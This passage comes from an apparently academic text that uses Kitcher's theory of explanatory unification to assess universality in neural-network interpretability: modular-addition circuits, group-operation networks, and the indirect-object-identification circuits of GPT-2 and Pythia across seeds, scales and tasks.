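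Zhong and colleagues tested the account by comparing both formulas with this network's scores, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation and the clock formula 75 per cent. They also measured how much a network's score for the right answer depends on a − b, since it should do so only under the pizza algorithm.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, they mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention became pizzas and those with mostly ordinary attention became clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher proportion of ordinary attention to become clocks, presumably because their other layers could do more of the computation. Such facts belong in the first line of a training derivation, and they partly explain why a network has one circuit and not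 the other. But some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, and one wide network with ordinary attention, found after several tries, was a pizza.

Most of the networks did not clearly fit either description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed the team's test for circular arrangements of the numbers, and about 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones did. The test was strict because it required each of the four main directions in a network's stored numbers to follow a single wave almost perfectly. A network that mixed several frequencies in one direction would fail, even if it then added by rotation. The results therefore don't show that two-thirds of the one-layer networks used a third algorithm, but neither formula has yet been shown to describe them.

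### Groups and representations

Modular addition is a mathematical *group*. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always amounts to a single operation in the set, one operation changes nothing, and every operation can be undone. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five cards form a group. Swapping the first two cards and then moving the top card to the bottom amounts to another of these reorderings. Unlike in addition, the order in which two reorderings are done usually matters. A network can learn such a group by taking two reorderings as input and predicting the combined result.

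Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that one algorithm works for every finite group. A *representation* ρ assigns a square grid of numbers, called a matrix, to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by

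Q(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest for the matrix that changes nothing, which is what the product becomes when c is correct. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

They tested this on seven groups and two architectures, using four random seeds for each combination, and trained another 50 networks on the five-card group. In the network they studied most closely, two representations accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the scores. When they removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product matrix for the more important representation, the network did worse than guessing.

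Every group has a fixed list of basic representations that a network can use. The 50 networks most often used two, but some used more, and which ones they used varied from seed to seed. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these tasks show weak but not strong universality, and that "interpreting a single network is insufficient for understanding behavior across networks."

Kitcher's account can accommodate this variation. An argument pattern can have a blank for the representation, just as it can have one for the frequency in modular addition, and the filling instructions can restrict the blank to a short list. Modulo 113, there are only 56 possible frequencies, so the pattern stays stringent while covering networks that share no frequency. Strong universality would make the pattern slightly more stringent, but the unification doesn't depend on it. Studying several seeds is still valuable,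 because a researcher who had seen only one network wouldn't know which parts of its circuit to leave blank in the pattern.

### Representations or cosets?

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same architecture on reorderings of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group, such as the reorderings that leave the card in fifth place where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed member of the larger group gives a *coset*. For example, the reorderings that move the card in fifth place to first place form one coset of this subgroup.

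One of their neurons can detect whether the combined reordering belongs to that coset. Suppose the reordering that comes first moves the card in fifth place to place k, and the other reordering then moves the card in place m to first place. The combination moves the fifth card to first place exactly when k = m. Up to scale, the neuron computes

ReLU(2k − 2m),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If k = 2 and m = 2, the output is zero. If k = 4 and m = 2, it is 4, which rules out that outcome. If k = 2 and m = 4, the output is again zero even though the places differ, so the network needs a partner neuron that computes ReLU(2m − 2k). There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place, and together they identify the reordering. The networks also used other subgroups in similar ways.

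Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. The activity of more than 99 per cent of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most neurons it was almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons without this property left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

They then tested their account by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution should prevent the two contributions from cancelling, and accuracy fell to zero. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The most telling test replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should let each neuron detect every mismatch on its own. The loss fell without retraining, an improvement that nothing in the matrix account predicts.

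Much of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account. Stander and colleagues proved that, for the kinds of subgroup the networks use, counting shared cosets gives scores that correlate with the traces, so trace-like scores don't prove that a network multiplies matrices. The researchers also looked for signs of matrix multiplication and found none except in the simplest representation, which records only whether a reordering is even or odd and whose matrices are single numbers.

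Each team had found its own circuit in all or nearly all of the networks it examined, so recurrence could not decide between them. Unifying power would not have helped either. The matrix account was broader because it also covered modular addition, but its premise about multiplying matrices was in doubt, and a derivation with an unaccepted premise cannot enter the explanatory store. Targeted changes to the networks settled more of the dispute than training more networks from different random seeds could have.

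### A combined account and a stricter test

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts were incomplete. They found that the networks do use representations, but in a way that requires no matrix multiplication. The main representation of the five-card group acts on a four-dimensional space, where one can place five evenly spaced arrows. The matrix for each reordering shuffles these arrows. The network only needs to store how far each shuffled arrow extends in some chosen direction, one of five possible numbers. The numbers in the coset example (2k and 2m, shifted to average zero) are of this kind.

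For inputs x and y and candidate z, the circuit's score is

f(z) = −Σ_{b,b′} bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹ z y⁻¹) b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)],

where b and b′ run over the arrows and a is the chosen direction. When z is correct, the matrix in the middle changes nothing, so bᵀρb′ is largest where b and b′ are the same arrow. But there the ReLU factor is zero, so the right answer escapes the largest deductions. Wu and colleagues proved for certain representations that the right answer always gets the highest score.

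They also wanted a test that did not depend on anyone judging whether a circuit looked right. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, builds an idealised network from the explanation, and calculates how far the real network could differ from it. From this, the program calculates an accuracy that the real network is guaranteed to reach. Running all 14,400 pairs through a five-card network gives its accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful here only if it gives a good guarantee with less computation.

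Their explanation produced guarantees three times faster than checking every input, and for 45 per cent of the five-card networks the guaranteed accuracy was at least 95 per cent. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. The remaining 55 per cent may not work as the explanation describes, or the method may have overestimated their possible error.

The work of Wu and colleagues is the nearest thing in the literature to a complete circuit derivation. They put a mathematical limit on how much the rest of the network can interfere, so the conclusion about accuracy follows from the premises. Ablation can support the premise of no interference only for the inputs and changes that researchers try.

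### Claims of deeper unity

Two later studies argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. To find 10 + 3 modulo 12, one can take the remainders of 13 after division by 3 and by 4, which are both 1. The numbers below 12 that leave a remainder of 1 are 1, 4, 7 and 10 for division by 3, and 1, 5 and 9 for division by 4. Each list is a coset, and the answer is 1, the only number on both lists.

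This does not work modulo 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use *approximate cosets* instead. At a given frequency, the numbers have an order around the circle, and an approximate coset is a run of neighbours in that order. Each neuron responds to such a run, and combining runs from several frequencies singles out the answer. The underlying claim about each neuron in the first layer is that its input has the form

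N(a, b) = cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n),

where n is the modulus and s and t are shifts. They call this a *simple neuron*.

They also proved a bound on how many frequencies a network needs. With m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer beats all others by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of n. Four are enough for an even chance of a margin of 0.1m when n is 59, and seven are enough when n is 3,481, the square of 59.

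To test the account, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers of both the clock and pizza designs, and networks without attention, with one to four layers and a wide range of training settings. As predicted, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of n, with one large exception. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned encoding of the inputs used all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies, and the researchers do not know why. They also replaced neurons with fitted waves, which usually preserved accuracy, although the later layers of transformers required additional waves in a + b. Networks trained modulo 66, which has exact cosets, tended to learn frequencies that used them.

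In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), most of them from the same team, compared the shapes formed by groups of neurons. For each pair of inputs, they treated the joint activity of all first-layer neurons with the same frequency as a point in space. They proved that the points for simple neurons form one of two shapes: a disc, as in the pizza algorithm, if the shifts for a and b are equal, or a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) if the shifts are independent.

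According to the paper's appendix, the researchers trained 703 networks of each of four designs, all on addition modulo 59. Two designs were transformers, one with fixed attention and the other with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention; one added the encoded inputs and the other placed them side by side. For each neuron, the researchers recorded which pair of inputs activated it most. They then compared the distributions of these pairs across designs, using a statistical distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The two transformer designs were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while their distances from the side-by-side design were between 0.17 and 0.21. The side-by-side networks formed toruses, and the other three designs mostly formed discs. Another experiment, with 100 seeds for each model and up to three layers, counted the holes in the shapes and gave much the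 same result.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit does not occur naturally, and they found a disc even in a network that Zhong's team had published as a clock. But the two teams mostly examined different stages of the calculation. The disc describes what enters the first layer of neurons, whereas the clock and pizza formulas describe the final scores. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also repeated one of Zhong's measurements, which compares how sensitive the scores are to each of the two inputs, and found a gap of 0.78 between the two kinds of transformer. Some individual networks overlapped, so neither of Zhong's measurements always identifies the type of attention. The networks seem to begin the calculation in nearly the same way and differ in degree in how they finish it.

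### Patterns and conclusions at each level

These accounts describe the networks at different levels of detail. Kitcher's theory suggests comparing the number of patterns needed at each level with what researchers can derive from them.

| Level of description | Patterns | Networks covered | What researchers can derive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock with fixed frequencies | One per set of frequencies; five for Nanda's five networks | One set of frequencies each | All the answers and, approximately, the individual scores |
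| Clock and pizza with blanks for frequencies | Two | Networks that place numbers on circles, mostly with one layer | The same, including which pairs a pizza handles poorly |
| Wu's arrows, with blanks for the group and representation | One, plus a simpler one for even and odd | One-layer networks trained on reorderings | Guaranteed accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of five-card networks |
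| Approximate Chinese remainder theorem | One | Transformers and attention-free networks with one to four layers, on modular addition | The answers and a sufficient number of frequencies, but not individual scores |
| Approximate cosets for all groups | One | Networks trained on any group, by conjecture | The kind of sets neurons respond to, but not the answers |

In an invented example, a hundred networks add modulo 59, half using the clock algorithm and half the pizza algorithm. Each network gives 3,481 answers, one for each pair of inputs, and 205,379 scores, one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer. If the patterns specify the frequencies, researchers might need close to a hundred patterns to derive all these outputs. If the patterns leave the frequencies blank, two are enough, and nothing is lost because the premises of each derivation supply the frequencies. This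 is a clear gain by Kitcher's criteria.

Replacing those two patterns with the approximate Chinese remainder theorem saves one more pattern. The hundred networks' 348,100 answers can still be derived, at least if their margins are large enough, but their 20.5 million scores cannot, so researchers would lose about 98 per cent of the conclusions. They could recover the scores by adding every neuron's shifts and strength to the premises, but that would in effect bring back the more detailed accounts. Even without an exact way to weigh patterns against conclusions, it is hard to see how saving one pattern could justify this loss.

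The best systematization would probably include the abstract pattern alongside the clock and pizza patterns, not in place of them. The abstract pattern applies to deeper networks and to designs for which nobody has shown that the clock or pizza formula holds, so it yields conclusions that the other two do not. There is also some evidence that networks use these circuits outside the original task. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a network trained on a broader arithmetic task that includes modular addition, and reports that one neuron's input almost perfectly matches a wave from Andrey Gromov's theoretical construction of a network that adds. One neuron is a small sample, but Prasetya thought explanations of networks lacked this kind of range.

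### Explanation or redescription

A description can cover many networks because it identifies something they share, or because it would fit almost anything. A description in terms of waves risks the latter, since any function of the numbers from 0 to p − 1 is a sum of waves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that the entire addition table can be written compactly in terms of waves, and notes that a network need not implement the formula literally. Finding waves in a network that adds is therefore unremarkable. It is more significant that a typical neuron uses only one frequency and that its shifts fit together with its outgoing weights, because most possible sets of weights have neither property.

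Approximate cosets add little to this. By McCracken's definition, the run of neighbours can have almost any length, up to the entire set of numbers. A single wave is always positive on some run of neighbours, so a simple neuron is bound to respond to an approximate coset. The statement that all these networks use approximate cosets follows from the claim about simple neurons and is much weaker. It redescribes the neurons in words that also suit the card-reordering networks. McCracken and colleagues are open about having tested none of the groups in between, and their conjecture about all groups would be more informative if it specified which approximate cosets a network must use. (The general problem of patterns loose enough to fit too much comes up again when comparing circuits.)

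The rest of their account is more than redescription. The claim about simple neurons could have been false, and in the later layers of transformers it partly is. The bound on frequencies adds information about networks of all sizes that the clock and pizza formulas don't give. But it doesn't quite explain the observed numbers of frequencies, because it shows that a few are enough, not that training will stop there. The networks that learned all n/2 frequencies also satisfy the bound. The premise that training stops at a few would have to come from an account of training.

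The disc and the torus likewise follow by algebra from the form of the neurons, so they explain why different designs look alike in the first layer. They don't explain why any network gets its sums right, because the later weights could turn the same disc into right or wrong answers. Explaining that also requires premises about the outgoing weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves such a result for networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that p is an odd prime, that each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b at the same frequency, and that the neuron's outgoing weights follow a wave whose shift is the sum of the other two shifts. Under these assumptions, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Because the shifts can be random, the premises cover many seeds, and they still entail the behaviour.

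None of these derivations explains why training produces single-frequency neurons, or why the frequencies vary. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes that, in networks with one hidden layer, each neuron starts with several frequencies and the random initial weights determine which one comes to dominate during training. If this is right, the same training derivation explains both why neurons settle on a single frequency under every seed and why that frequency varies between seeds.

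## Language-task circuits across model sizes, training and inputs

A language model, unlike a small arithmetic network, has too many possible inputs to test them all, so researchers choose a narrow task and study the model on sample sentences. The circuit they find therefore depends on their sentences and method as well as on the model. If the circuits found in two models differ, the reason may be a difference in how the models work or in how researchers studied them.

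### Indirect object identification

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should predict "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it in GPT-2 small to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Most of these heads contribute to a procedure with three steps:

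1. *Detect the repeated name.* Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first one. Induction heads, working with previous-token heads, also pick up the repetition.
2. *Turn attention away from it.* S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") use this information to make later heads attend less to "John".
3. *Copy the other name.* Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score.

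GPT-2 small also has negative name-mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to and so work against the right answer.

In Kitcher's form, the circuit derivation might be:

1. In network N, heads of group D detect when a name has occurred before.
2. When they do, heads of group S make heads of group M attend less to the repeated name than to the other name.
3. Heads of group M raise a name's score more, the more they attend to it.
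4. On texts of kind I, the rest of N does not cancel the resulting difference in scores.
5. Texts of kind I contain two names, and exactly one of them occurs twice.
6. On texts of kind I, N gives the unrepeated name a higher score than the repeated one.

Lines 1 to 5 are premises, and line 6 follows from them. The filling instructions allow D, S and M to be any groups of heads, as long as they come in that order. The pattern is fairly stringent because it specifies what each group does and what it passes on. Its conclusion is limited, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank some other word above both.

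### How researchers extract and score a circuit

Wang and colleagues found the heads by *path patching*. They ran the model on an original sentence and an altered one, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end. They then reran the original, giving one head its output from the altered sentence and holding the other heads at their original outputs. This showed how the change would affect certain later heads. In a final run, they passed on only that effect, which showed how much the path from the first head to the later ones mattered to the answer. They started with the heads that affected the answer directly and worked backwards.

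The usual measure of the answer is the *logit difference*, LD, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". A circuit C is *faithful* if it preserves this difference when researchers ablate everything else:

F(C) = (average LD of C with the rest of the model ablated) / (average LD of the intact model).

For the IOI circuit, F was 87 per cent. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete, meaning that it included everything the model uses for the task, and minimal, meaning that it contained nothing unnecessary. They reported that these tests supported their account but also revealed gaps in it.

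An F of 87 per cent does not mean that the circuit gets 87 per cent of the answers right. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* also warns that such scores are very sensitive to details of the experiment, such as whether researchers preserve only the connections they selected, called *edges*, or everything that the selected heads send out. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of a partial circuit in a model with 1.4 billion weights was 85 percentage points higher when they preserved everything the heads sent out.

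Path patching by hand is slow, so most recent studies use automatic methods. One of these, ACDC, starts with the whole network and removes edges one at a time, as long as each removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. *Attribution patching* is faster because it estimates the importance of every edge at once. For edge e, the estimate is

s(e) = (a′_e − a_e) · g_e,

where a_e and a′_e are the signals that the edge carries for the original and altered sentences. The factor g_e is the slope of the task score with respect to that signal, averaged over several points between the two inputs. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest estimates. Neither method reveals what the selected parts do, so someone still has to work that out before the result can support a premise like line 2.

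### Changing heads in the Pythia models

Early research on how circuits develop in training mostly used very small models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, and its makers saved 154 snapshots during training.

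The team studied IOI and three other tasks, in which the models had to choose a pronoun to match a name, complete a date range with a later year, or make a verb agree with its subject ("The keys on the cabinet are"). For each model, task and snapshot, it used attribution patching to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

Models of different sizes mostly learned a task after training on similar amounts of text. Name-mover heads, for instance, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI. But individual heads sometimes changed function. One head in the fifth layer of Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads replaced those that changed, and the model's performance did not collapse.

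To find out whether the procedure had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training and tested each of its steps at earlier snapshots. For each step they calculated

share = (effect of heads of the expected type) / (effect of all heads that could contribute to the step).

They identified the heads again at every snapshot, so a step could keep a high share even if different heads carried it out. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly stable, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that act directly on the answer. The larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights, also had high shares.

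These results favour the argument pattern, which keeps its conclusions as long as D, S and M can stand for any suitable heads. A pattern that named particular heads would need one version for early training and another for later, even for a single model. The argument pattern does lose a little stringency, because line 1 cannot specify how heads detect the repetition. The circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads and relies on induction heads to do this, whereas the larger models use both.

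The support for the premises is incomplete. A share of 50 per cent means that heads outside the described procedure account for half of a step's effect. Pythia models also have *copy-suppression heads*, which lower the score of the repeated name and so help with the task directly. The pattern includes these only as part of "the rest of N", so we can derive the right preference from it without describing everything that produces that preference. The team tested the steps of the procedure only for IOI, and warned that harder tasks might permit more than one algorithm.

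The agreement between sizes is also weaker evidence for universality than it may seem, because all the Pythia models share a design and a training set. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills that are useful most often, which would explain why models trained on the same text learn them at similar times. If so, the agreement comes from the shared training text, which another family of models might not have.

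### Other languages and other seeds

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same But Different*, compared models trained on entirely different text. GPT-2 small had learned mainly from English, and a model called CPM from Chinese. The two have the same architecture and the same number of weights. On translated IOI sentences, GPT-2 preferred the correct name 99.5 per cent of the time and CPM 84.5 per cent. (The correct name was CPM's top prediction in only 57.5 per cent of cases, which is why line 6 only compares the two names.)

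Path patching revealed duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads in both models. The clearest difference was that GPT-2 had negative name movers, while CPM had a copy-suppression head that got its information directly from the duplicate-token heads. The pattern's conclusion therefore holds for both models, and the difference falls under line 4. This comparison tests universality better than the one between Pythia sizes, because the two models shared no training text. But it covers only one model per language, and Zhang and colleagues relied on the roles that Wang's team had already described, an approach that is better at confirming a known circuit than at finding an unfamiliar one.

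Neither comparison isolates the effect of the random seed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in seed. All six were at least 98.9 per cent accurate on IOI. For every one of the 16,384 subsets of each model's 14 most influential heads, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from a different prompt and recorded how often the model's answer changed to suit that prompt.

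GPT-2 small needed three heads to pass the test reliably, and each of the other five needed two. With a stricter threshold of 95 per cent, the five models no longer agreed, since some needed two heads and others three. One model even went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. (The numbers are much smaller than Wang's 26 because the rest of the model continues to run normally during this test.)

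A pattern that specified the number of heads would have to be split into separate patterns for different seeds, and perhaps for different snapshots of one model. But the count depends on a threshold, and a model just above the threshold may hardly differ from one just below it. The count also doesn't show what the heads do. Differences in the count are evidence against a very detailed form of universality, but by themselves they neither support nor undermine lines 1 to 3.

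### Seventy-five circuits from five models

Researchers can get different circuits for the same model and task by changing the input. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this for a copying task. A model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words and then the first five again, and it has to predict the target. The researchers varied how common the words were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed sample. They ran ACDC three times in each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

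They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. They also tested the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions, which they called the universal core.

| Model | Overlap within a frequency band | Overlap between bands | Circuit accuracy kept by the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 66.9% |
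| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 44.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 13.7% |

The core is "universal" only across inputs within one model. It is not a set of edges that the five models share, and they could hardly share one, because they have different numbers of layers and heads. The last column therefore doesn't show that larger models have less in common with one another.

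It also doesn't show that the larger models use a different mechanism for each frequency band, because repeating the extraction within a band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did. Suppose a model can send the same information by two routes, each sufficient by itself. ACDC may keep one route on one run and the other on the next. The edges common to both runs would then include neither route, so the core would fail even though both circuits work. Bayat Makou and colleagues think larger models have more of this redundancy. In every model except the smallest, adding the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the core and the full circuit.

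The team also tested directly whether the differing edges had different functions. They took the edges that ACDC had found in only one condition, added them to the core, and measured the effect on all five conditions. The other four improved 81 to 97 per cent as much as the condition the edges came from. In the four larger models, when the researchers replaced the internal state for a prompt from one band with the state for a prompt from another, the answer changed to match the replacement at least 94 per cent of the time.

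Tests like these might miss real differences, so the researchers built a case where they knew there was one. They trained ten small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of the ten, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on the layers of neurons. In these six, the circuits for copying and recall had an overlap of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one did not help with the other. The method can evidently detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

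If the filling instructions for a circuit require an exact list of edges, researchers will need almost as many patterns as extractions. One pattern covers all the conditions and keeps its conclusions if the instructions instead require a previous-token head and an induction head. The researchers found that heads of these kinds were concentrated in the cores. In Pythia-1B, every head they classed as an induction head belonged to the core. The role-based pattern is less stringent than a list of edges, but much of the list's extra detail comes from accidents of pruning.

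Bayat Makou and colleagues got similar results for subject–verb agreement, where the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. They did not test whether the models treat common and rare words differently at particular positions in the text or in features within a component. Their result also may not extend to changes in sentence structure. They cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which different IOI templates produced systematically different circuits, although name movers kept their general role. Franco and colleagues did not test whether each circuit also worked on the other templates, so it is unclear whether the IOI pattern has to be split by sentence structure.

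### Overlap between tasks

A circuit that helped with several tasks might answer Prasetya's complaint that explanations of neural networks have too little range. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a promising example from GPT-2 Medium. The model's circuits for IOI and for a second task, copying an item from a list of options, shared about 78 per cent of their heads and used largely the same process. An argument pattern with a blank for the kind of item might cover both tasks.

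But overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared process. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between how often each head in a multilingual model was active on English and Chinese IOI. The correlation between English IOI and an unrelated task on verb tenses was still 0.48, so some heads seem to be useful for almost any task.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined this problem in five models and six tasks, including IOI, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10 per cent of components (attention heads or whole blocks of neurons) with the highest importance scores. The task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of the examples. They then repeated the process with individual neurons instead of whole components.

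| Measure | Heads and whole blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits were consistent within a task, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but little of the circuit for one example recurred in the circuits for most other examples. These results come from a form of attribution patching. A second method gave the same contrast, with somewhat larger differences between the component circuits for different tasks.

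The choice of method had a surprisingly large effect on the components selected. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Researchers who used different methods on two models could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between models.

Most of the overlap probably comes from blocks of neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block and little else. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence against the comparison in GPT-2 Medium, which concerned attention heads and took their roles into account. Li and Subramani also allow that some overlap may be real reuse of general operations.

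For an argument pattern, a list of components is too general and a list of neurons too specific. If C stands for nearly the same blocks in addition and in IOI, the list can't explain why the model adds in one case and names a person in the other. The premise about what C does has to explain that, so it must be different for each task. If C stands for the neurons that matter on a particular example, researchers may need a separate pattern for almost every example, which would again mean explaining the network one input at a time.

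The IOI pattern avoids both problems by describing the roles of heads, but Li and Subramani's results do not test it directly because their automatic methods select components without identifying roles. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI did not change the models' accuracy on the task, perhaps because the heads do the important computation. Ablating the component circuit for IOI, however, lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and composition.

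### Which programming concepts get their own neurons

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) asked which aspects of a model's organisation carry over to another model. The study compared two models that write computer code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, using 58 Python and 57 Rust programming concepts, including loops, conditional statements and instructions for importing other code.

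For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts in which its keyword did its normal job and others in which the same word appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. Let A be the set of neurons in a layer that were active on all the normal prompts, and B the corresponding set for the others. The *concept fraction* is

|A \ B| / |A|,

the proportion of neurons in A that are not also in B. A high fraction suggests that the model has neurons for the concept itself and not just for the word.

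The rankings of concepts by fraction were moderately similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. But the processing took place at different depths. The fractions were highest around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The number of active neurons also grew differently from layer to layer. For a group of simple Python keywords, Qwen had a burst of activity in layers 2 and 3, whereas DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

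A single pattern could cover both models if it concluded only that a model tends to devote neurons to some concepts more than others. If it also specified the layers or how activity builds up, researchers would have to split it into one pattern per model. The difference between these models is more drastic than the changes of attention head in Pythia, because it affects how the processing is organised overall and not just which component does a particular job.

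Wilam compares only two models, so it can't show which differences in design, data or random start are responsible, or whether a third model would fit either description. The study also uses "circuit" for a set of active neurons, without tracing the connections between them. It tested ablation only in Qwen on Python, where four of seven concepts passed clearly, two passed narrowly and one failed. The agreement between rankings is therefore mostly evidence about shared features and provides little evidence about whether the models use them in the same computation.

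It may be more useful for a training derivation. Wilam argues that a concept gets more neurons of its own when its keyword is less ambiguous. In both models, concept fractions were two to three times higher for Rust, which has stricter syntax, than for Python. A premise about the ambiguity of words in the training data could help explain why separately trained models devote neurons to the same concepts, but not why one model handles them in its early layers and the other much later.

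## When two circuits count as the same mechanism

A pattern that requires only heads with certain roles covers more models than one that lists particular heads and connections. Loosening a pattern's filling instructions never excludes a network it already covered, and often admits new ones. Researchers who want to find universality can therefore usually find it by describing circuits more loosely. A report that a circuit recurs means little unless readers know how similar two circuits had to be to count as the same.

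### What a looser description costs

In *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, Kitcher counts one pattern as more stringent than another of the same logical form if each of its blanks allows only replacements that the other also allows, and at least one blank allows fewer. He counts one set of patterns as unifying better than another if it does at least as well on conclusions, stringency and number of patterns, and better on at least one of them.

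The rule for sets doesn't rank a pattern against a looser version of it, because the looser version yields more conclusions but is less stringent. Kitcher hoped that in such cases there would always be a third option with the advantages of both. He called this principle (O), for optimism, and admitted that he didn't know whether it was true.

If the third pattern keeps the same form and vocabulary, it can't be as stringent as the strict one and also cover more networks, because it would allow only the replacements that the strict one allows. To cover both transformers and Mamba, for example, researchers would need a new concept that applied to both attention heads and short convolutions without making the pattern less stringent. Physicists have sometimes found such a concept. Kitcher's example is Maxwell, who showed that "transverse wave travelling at speed c" describes light as well as electromagnetic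 radiation.

### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Neurophysiologists classify cells by several properties at once. Trott borrows this idea and proposes five axes along which a finding about one model might hold for another. Which of these axes matter depends on the derivation.

| Axis | What the networks share | Where it enters a derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Premises about what each component does |
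| Relational | The same links between components | Premises about what one component passes to another |
| Positional | Components in the same layer or at a similar depth | Usually only the order of the components |
| Developmental | Components that form at a similar point in training | Training derivations only |
| Configurational | Components in a similar region of weight space or activity space | Only where researchers derive a component's job from its weights |

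Trott thinks the functional axis is probably the only one strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function. A Kitcher pattern usually needs the relational axis too. GPT-2's position-copying heads would count as ordinary induction heads if they were judged by function alone. Only the premise about what the earlier head passes on excludes them. The pattern for curve detectors also needs the configurational axis, since it specifies the signs and positions of weights.

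According to Trott, induction heads correspond on every axis except the configurational one. The circuit derivation doesn't require this much agreement, but Trott argues that the extra agreement should make researchers more confident that they have found the same mechanism. Agreement in timing adds only a little confidence, because several specialised circuits start to form after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens, and two different mechanisms could easily appear at the same time.

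### Comparing networks without describing them

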